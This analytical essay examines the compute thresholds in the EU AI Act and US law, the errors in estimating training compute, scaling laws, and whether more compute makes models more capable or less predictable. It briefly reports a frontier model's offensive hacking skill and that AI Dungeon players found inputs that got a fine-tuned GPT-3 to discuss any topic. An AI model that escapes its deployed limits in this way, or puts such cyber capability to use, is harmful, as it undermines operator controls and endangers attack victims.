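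Neither the Act nor its recitals explain why the negotiators settled on 10^25, but the compute used to train the models of the time suggests a reason. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in the week of the agreement, about 5 × 10^25. The start-up Inflection reported using 10^25 for Inflection-2, which was not enough for the presumption to apply, because it requires more than that. So 10^25 was the highest power of ten that GPT-4 exceeded. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered no models at the time, since the first one that Epoch AI places above that level, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

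This explanation also fits the definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models. But it is an inference from estimates, some made later, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. If the explanation is right, the negotiators drew the line around the leading models of 2023. That would not mean anyone had found a level of compute at which models become dangerous.

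### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed five weeks before the European agreement, set its threshold ten times higher. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a third threshold in the order, for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast internal connections. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

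The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26, which was to apply only until the Department of Commerce set its own criteria. Since no known model had reached that level, the order applied in practice to the next generation of models, which the government wanted to hear about in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard meant to rise over time so that it only ever affects a small number of frontier systems. Clark similarly argued that very few companies were likely to have spent 100 million dollars on a single training run, but that many had spent more than ten million. He predicted that the Union would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

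President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws have since used its threshold of 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that amount, including later fine-tuning, and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. The American definitions include integer operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. A developer that managed to do much of its training in integer arithmetic could therefore argue that those operations don't count under the AI Act.

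### How many models exceed 10^25

Epoch AI's latest published list has 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it believes are below the line but can't rule out. Müller and Kuqi counted 22 as of August 2025, so the count depends on who makes the estimate. Epoch AI's list includes models from Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and ByteDance and Huawei in China. It has no models released after mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is certainly higher.

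Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) centrally projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If the central projection is roughly right, the American threshold now covers about as many models as the European one did in mid-2025. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

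These totals also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts distinct large training runs, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Counting every released variant separately would give much larger totals.

### Where the count goes wrong

Errors in the count make no legal difference for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the European threshold, so even a tenfold error would leave the model in the same class. Errors matter for models near the threshold, and several kinds of error are larger than the 30 percent the Commission allows. Even an honest error within that margin can determine whether a provider notifies the Commission, since one whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations could estimate 9.5 × 10^24 and see no reason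 to do so.

Outsiders face the greatest uncertainty, because many developers publish neither the number of parameters nor the amount of data. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list, and gives no figure for eight. When it lacks technical details, it often estimates a language model's compute by working out how much would normally produce the model's benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the European threshold. Such estimates also cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because they are based on that assumption. In Epoch AI's wider database, even estimates labelled "confident" may be off by a factor of three, and "speculative"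 ones by a factor of thirty.

The AI Office can demand the figures from providers, which removes most of the guesswork, but it then relies on the providers' own records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regime with a compute threshold has an independent technical way to check that reported totals are accurate or that developers have disclosed all relevant runs.

Another mistake is to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model consists partly of many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With only the parameters in use, the 6PD rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. With all the parameters, it gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The smaller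 figure is right because the chips never perform the other operations. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters and offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It gives no version for mixtures of experts, although *Thomson* shows that the adjustment is simple.

The speed used in the hardware method depends on the number format, because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The European Commission's example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, which applies to 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same chip reaches 1,979 trillion. The data sheet lists 3,958 trillion, but Clark points out that this figure relies on a shortcut for skipping zeros that developers generally can't use in training. A provider who picks the wrong figure can therefore misjudge the total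 by a factor of two or four. The 6PD rule avoids this problem because the number of operations stays the same when the format changes. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so 10^25 operations take about half as many chip-hours in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic.

Discarded work is harder to classify. Rejected synthetic examples count and failed experiments do not, but the guidelines do not mention training that is undone. When a large training run goes wrong partway through, engineers return to a saved copy of the model and repeat the stretch that failed. The abandoned stretch updated parameters, but those updates were discarded. It probably does not count under the Commission's general rule, since it contributed nothing to the model's capabilities. A provider who multiplies chips by hours will include it unless someone subtracts it, and Clark's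 allowance of an extra 50% for bugs and failures suggests that the difference can be substantial.

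## Why more compute usually means a more capable model

Recital 111 treats training compute as an approximation of what a model can do. The evidence comes partly from experiments in which researchers train similar models with different amounts of compute, and partly from comparisons of released models. The experiments mostly measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training.

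The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50 percent, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave 10 percent, the loss is 2.30. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, and a lower average means better predictions.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent (10^−0.05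 ≈ 0.89). Some of their trends held while the scale grew more than ten-million-fold.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a model's shape had little effect on its loss. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This helps the case for a compute threshold, because the total number of training operations would be a poor guide to capability if performance depended mainly on such design choices.

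Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They summarised the results in a formula:

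L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (P in the 6PD rule), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B scale these two terms, while α and β determine how fast they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

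They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. A model with a better balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with less than a third of the compute. Total compute therefore predicts loss well only if the developer has divided it sensibly between size and data. Most developers have a strong reason to do so, because large training runs are expensive.

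### The loss at 10^25 operations

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb. With D = 20N, the training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². A budget of 10^25 operations then pays for a model with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(2.9 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(5.8 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 1.85

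The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 580 billion | 2.01 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 |

Predicted loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, with no jump at the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations has a predicted loss only 0.005 higher than one trained with 1.1 × 10^25, although the law presumes high-impact capabilities only for the second. The curve therefore gives no reason to set the threshold at 10^25 rather than 5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25. It also flattens, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

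The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents too coarsely and that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37

With the unrounded constants, the loss is 1.96 at 10^24 operations and 1.91 at 10^25. The drop is smaller than in the table, but the curve is just as smooth. The correction also removed a contradiction, since the original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, and the new ones imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows because α and β are almost equal.

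These predicted losses are not reliable to the second decimal. Hoffmann and colleagues used at most 3 × 10^21 operations in the experiments that compared model sizes at fixed budgets, so applying the formula at 10^25 means extrapolating by a factor of more than 3,000. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further they are from that data. Smooth curves predict very well over shorter distances. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the best loss at each budget lay within 0.5 percent of a fitted curve, and runs with up to about ten times more compute continued to follow it.

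Many developers also deliberately depart from 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but smaller models are cheaper to run, so companies often train them on far more text than the rule suggests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Such a model has a somewhat higher loss than its developer could have achieved with the same training compute.

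### From loss to ability

The AI Act is concerned with what a model can do. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, but predicting text well often requires other skills. A model that gives a high probability to "408" after "17 × 24 =" has either memorised the product or can multiply. The program code, proofs and case reports in training text contain so many such cases that a model cannot reach a low loss without predicting many of them correctly.

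But the loss is an average, and most tokens are easy. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations lowers it by 0.067 in the example. In the extreme case where the whole improvement came from one token in a hundred, the model's probability for the right answer at those tokens could rise from 0.1 percent to about 77 percent. A tiny change in the average can therefore come from a large change in a particular skill, and the average doesn't show which one.

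The language models Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with about the same amount of compute, but their results show how loosely compute and capability are connected. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

Researchers at Apple have tried to predict test scores directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, all with the same recipe, and tested them on twelve benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). They fitted this formula for each benchmark:

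−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing if the test is multiple choice. C is the training compute, and A and α are new constants for each benchmark. The formula produces an S-shaped curve, in which scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off as they approach 100 percent.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. This is the best evidence that compute itself improves abilities, because the researchers kept the training recipe the same. However, even the largest of these models used about 250 times less compute than 10^25 operations.

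Predicting the loss first and the score from the loss worked less well. In a direct comparison, this detour gave average errors of more than 4 points, against 1.5 for the formula above, because small mistakes in the loss grow in the second step. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports much larger errors, of 16 to 24 points, when it used a similar two-step method on tests where the small models scored close to zero. The method predicted that the larger models would stay there, and they didn't. (Whether such abilities appear abruptly matters more for the claim that large models are unpredictable.)

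Scores also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, the models improved at general questions as compute grew but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Some tests also don't show progress at small scale. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports small training runs in which scores on eight of eleven benchmarks rose clearly with compute. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, were still at chance with 10^20 operations, and scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell. Chinchilla, trained with several thousand times as much compute, scored 74.9 percent on WinoGrande and 83.7 percent on BoolQ.

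### Compute and test scores across released models

Regulators deal with models from many companies, which use different data and methods. Across these models, more compute still goes with better scores, but with much more scatter. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) covers two difficult benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, most models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations barely beat random guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, the rise was about 17 points, but the trend was much noisier. Both comparisons leave out many of the best models because Epoch AI, which published the comparisons, had no compute estimates for those models.

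Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so Epoch AI also combines many of them in its Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty:

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

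The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and the parameter *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and *a* = 5, GPT-4 would score 12 percent and GPT-5 would score 96 percent.

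The method uses no information about compute, so any relation it shows between compute and capability is a finding, not an assumption. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They measured the slope within three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Ten times the compute added 0.46 to the capability of Llama 2 models but 0.28 to that of Llama 3.1 models, so the benefit of more compute varied considerably even within one company. Epoch AI has since switched the index to a Bayesian statistical model, in November 2026 according to its *Our latest work*.

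*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson at MIT, is the largest attempt to separate the effect of compute from other influences. It analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, which developers train to work through long intermediate steps before answering. It compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while allowing for each model's developer and release period. Ten times the compute more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a score from 50 to about 69 percent.

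Yet compute accounted for only 32 percent of the differences in score across all 809 models, and 45 percent among those of the major developers. The rest came from the developer, general technical progress and, above all, features of individual models. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, the most efficient tenth used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth. Two such models with the same training compute could score 50 percent and 78 percent.

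The paper attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, which would support a threshold meant to find the most advanced models. But this share may be too high. It comes from breaking down the scores of the best model at the beginning of the period, Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end, GPT-4.5. The paper also says that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Llama 2 70B was trained on about two trillion tokens, so by the 6PD rule its training took 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives more than eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known training run. If the growth refers to these two models, the paper's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too high, which would exaggerate the role of compute and explain why GPT-4.5 looks unusually inefficient in the analysis.

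*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the scatter by estimating the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute, defined as the level that only 2 percent of models exceed. It covers about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks, and counts only pre-training compute.

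The best attainable score followed an S-shaped curve as compute grew. At 10^24 operations, it was 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on the hardest MATH problems. On four benchmarks, a curve fitted to models from one period also fit the next period's models well, but on mathematics the newer models kept scoring above the curve. Scores were less regular for models fresh from pre-training, and the larger ones often scored below the smaller ones.

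These results suggest that compute is a better indicator of a model's potential than of its actual performance. That is a reasonable property for a measure used in a law about serious risks, because someone may later bring out abilities that the original developer did not. But the potential it indicates is general. Zhang and colleagues reduced the six sets of scores to three underlying factors, which together captured about 95 percent of the variation, and only one of the three rose clearly with compute.

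The kind of training can also matter more than scale. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 19 open models on tasks that involve reasoning under uncertainty. The type of model (basic, writing out its steps, or trained specifically to reason) accounted for 86 percent of the variation in success, and the number of parameters accounted for 9 percent. The sample is small and parameters are not the same as compute, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

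*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, whereas the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and other later stages. Heim and Koessler argue that including these stages has no empirical basis. They say fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, but later improvements could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. An operation used in fine-tuning can therefore improve a model's abilities far more than one used in pre-training, but the Act counts them equally. Heim and Koessler still support compute thresholds as a first filter, though they call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities".

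### Which models compute can sort

Compute is a more reliable proxy when the difference in compute between two models is larger. The figures from Mertens and colleagues allow a rough calculation for two models from the same developer and period, assuming that the scatter follows a bell curve. The model with more compute would score higher in about 63 percent of cases if it had twice as much, about 87 percent if it had ten times as much, and about 99 percent if it had a hundred times as much.

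Compute can therefore separate the largest models of a given year from the small ones with few mistakes, but it cannot rank models trained with similar amounts. This is a problem for any fixed threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, falls just below the European threshold, and its compute is almost no reason to think it less capable than a model just above.

Comparing models from different years by their compute is even less reliable, because newer models are generally more capable for the same amount of compute. A 2026 model trained with 10^25 operations should do better than a 2023 model trained with the same total, so that total does not correspond to a fixed level of ability.

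Loss and language benchmarks can't be used to compare the capabilities of different types of model. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and the way the text is split into tokens. A language model that guessed uniformly at random among the 50,257 tokens they used would have a loss of 10.8, while a protein model that did the same among the 20 standard amino acids would have a loss of 3.0, though neither would have learned anything. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its benchmark index even if they are very capable in their own field. A protein model could be trained with less compute than a chatbot and get a very low score on MMLU-Pro, yet still be far better at designing proteins.

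## Whether more compute makes outputs less predictable

According to the German rationale, a model's outputs become harder to foresee as its training compute grows. Whether that is true depends on what someone wants to foresee. The word "unpredictable" covers four different problems:

- which abilities a training run will produce;
- what a finished model will answer to a given input;
- on which easy tasks it will fail;
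- whether it will behave in use as it did in tests.

A model can be easy to predict in one respect and hard to predict in another, and training compute does not affect all four respects in the same way.

### Which abilities a training run will produce

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but in early studies individual skills did not seem to improve as smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the model with 13 billion parameters and 80 percent for the one with 175 billion. Small versions of Gopher scored under 30 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 percent, but the full model scored 60 percent. In a family of Google models, the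 share of generated programs that worked hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in parameters, then rose from 6 to 13 percent when the number of parameters doubled.

Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's performance to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on a particular day. Loss is also an average, so it can hide a sudden change in a single skill.

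*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability: one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If many abilities were like this, the German rationale would have solid support, because each larger training run could produce new skills, including dangerous ones, that nobody could have foreseen from earlier runs.

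### How the scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests accept an answer only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

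| Tokens right | Answers entirely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy per token from 80 to 95 percent raises the share of entirely correct answers from about 11 to 60 percent. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden. A model with 50 percent accuracy per token gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test and seem unable to do the task at all.

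The GPT-3 example looks much less dramatic when scored this way. If the sum of two three-digit numbers is treated as four independent digits, success rates of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 32, 53 and 95 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of score by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The jumps disappeared when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks with 39 preferred ways of scoring. Researchers had reported emergent abilities under only four of these, and two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. Finally, they made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly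 just by choosing a suitable score.

The independence assumption is not strictly true, as the paper acknowledges. More importantly, an all-or-nothing score is the right one for many harms. A cyberattack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do no damage. If a model's reliability at each step rises smoothly from 80 to 95 percent, the share of attacks it completes still jumps from 11 to 60 percent. That jump matters to the victim, but an evaluator who measures the individual steps may be able to predict it.

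Some jumps in ability also remain when researchers change how they score the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes jumps that appear when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting values. The model learns the skill in some runs and not in others, with little in between. The average over many runs still rises gradually with scale, so more compute improves the odds of learning the skill. But a developer who can afford only one full-size run cannot know in advance whether the model will learn it.

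*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several measures, including word length and vocabulary. These measures are continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the breaks. But the models were small, so abrupt changes do not require a large training run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses another explanation, that an ability improves sharply once the pre-training loss falls below a critical level. If so, a developer could forecast the loss quite well but would learn the critical level only after some model had passed it.

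### How good the forecasts are

It is easier to show afterwards that a curve was smooth than to predict its next point. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models. Krajewski and colleagues did make accurate forecasts, but only over a short distance and with a fixed training recipe. The large misses in *Hinted Scaling Laws* suggest that forecasts are worst for abilities that no existing model has yet, which are the abilities a regulator would most like to know about.

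Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking, shows how large a surprise can be. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

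The index mainly measures exploit development, or writing code that takes advantage of a known flaw. The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme included up to 100 million dollars of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

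The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also saw uneven improvement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued progress on hacking puzzles but a significant gain on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. One would expect this result if the model had become somewhat more reliable at each step, because those gains compound over many steps.

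The skill came seven months early, but it may still have been predictable. Epoch AI measured that lead against a trend over time, and an unusually large training run would put a model ahead of such a trend even if its skill were normal for its compute. The blogger thezvi takes roughly this view in *Claude Mythos #3*, and sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time that had passed. If that is right, someone who knew the size of the training run would have been less surprised than someone who knew only the date.

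The breadth of these models is a better argument for the German rationale, because a developer has more to check when a model can do more things. Ganguli and colleagues point out that some abilities remain unknown until a user happens to ask for them, and that larger models tend to be harder to characterise. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

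Compute contributes to this kind of unpredictability mostly when a training run is much larger than earlier ones. In 2023, a run of 10^25 operations was close to the largest anyone had done. Dozens of models have since exceeded that figure, so a developer training another model of that size can largely infer its abilities from earlier ones. This favours a threshold that moves with the most advanced models over one fixed at a set number of operations.

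### What a model will answer

Some of the variation in a model's answers is intentional. The software usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same question nearly always gets the same answer, whether the model is large or small.

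When a question has a right answer, a more accurate model is also more predictable. If a model is right nine times out of ten, anyone who knows the answers can predict nine out of ten of its outputs. More compute generally raises accuracy, which counts against the German rationale, but the remaining errors could become more erratic.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

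error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A model that chooses the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that chooses a different wrong option each time has a lot of variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0 (every error is consistent) to 1 (every error is erratic).

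The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included exam questions from GPQA and MMLU, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers per question. When asked the same question about being disconnected many times, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

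The Qwen3 models allow the cleanest comparison of sizes. Alibaba trained them all on about 36 trillion tokens, so the larger models also used more compute, up to roughly 7 × 10^24 operations by the 6PD rule. Larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the erratic share of their errors stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

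Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model's behaviour becomes less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.50, half of it variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.30, of which 60 percent is variance. The larger model counts as more incoherent because variance makes up more of its error, but the variance itself has fallen from 0.25 to 0.18, so users would see fewer unpredictable mistakes.

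The length of a model's reasoning was a better guide to how erratic its errors were than the model's size. Errors became more erratic the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. At a given reasoning length, the errors of Qwen3 models of all sizes were about equally erratic. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more erratic in attempts with longer-than-median reasoning, even though those attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

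This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors, since a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, made errors slightly less erratic in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This result favours the second explanation.

Averaging repeated answers helps more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32, and the variance was inversely proportional to group size. An operator can therefore make a model's answers more consistent without further training by running it several times and averaging the results. This often doesn't work for actions, because a model that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually can't start again from the same position.

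How unpredictable a single answer is depends mainly on how hard the task is, how long the model works on it and how its operator runs it. More training compute reduces errors overall, and at most it changes the mix of errors that remain on the hardest questions. Long reasoning also uses inference compute, the computation spent on running a finished model, and the European threshold does not count compute from ordinary use by customers.

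### Failures on easy tasks

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined whether language models that solve hard problems also solve easy ones, as people usually expect of machines. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and rearranging information. They compared the results with how difficult people find each task, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning the model declined to answer or evaded the question.

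The models did better on tasks that people found easier. But at every level of difficulty, even the most advanced models made some mistakes that people would fail to notice. The newer models also avoided fewer questions, and tended to give a plausible wrong answer where early models often gave no usable one.

Accuracy and the number of misleading answers can increase together. For example, an old model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoid 40 and get 20 wrong, while its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor is much better by the usual measure, accuracy, but it misleads users almost twice as often.

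In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that user supervision will not solve the problem, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong results. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and society, summarised the finding for Science Media Centre Spain as better performance on difficult tasks and less reliability on simple ones.

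This is the strongest evidence for the German rationale in its original form, which is about outputs and users. But it doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the models differed in both scale and post-training, the fine-tuning after pre-training that makes them follow instructions and answer as people prefer. Developers can use post-training to make a large or small model say "I don't know" more or less often.

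However, the study also found that the larger and more heavily post-trained models were generally less sensitive to how someone phrased a question, although some weak spots remained. By that measure, they were more predictable.

The main study covers models up to GPT-4, so its rates are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is above the European threshold. These examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that the failures still happened but not how often.

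Unforeseen errors would matter less if a model could indicate which of its answers were doubtful. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Scale seems to improve calibration. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the questions were suitably formatted. But post-training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of MMLU questions was 0.007 after pre-training and 0.074 after post-training. Pre-training compute was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the tenfold increase.

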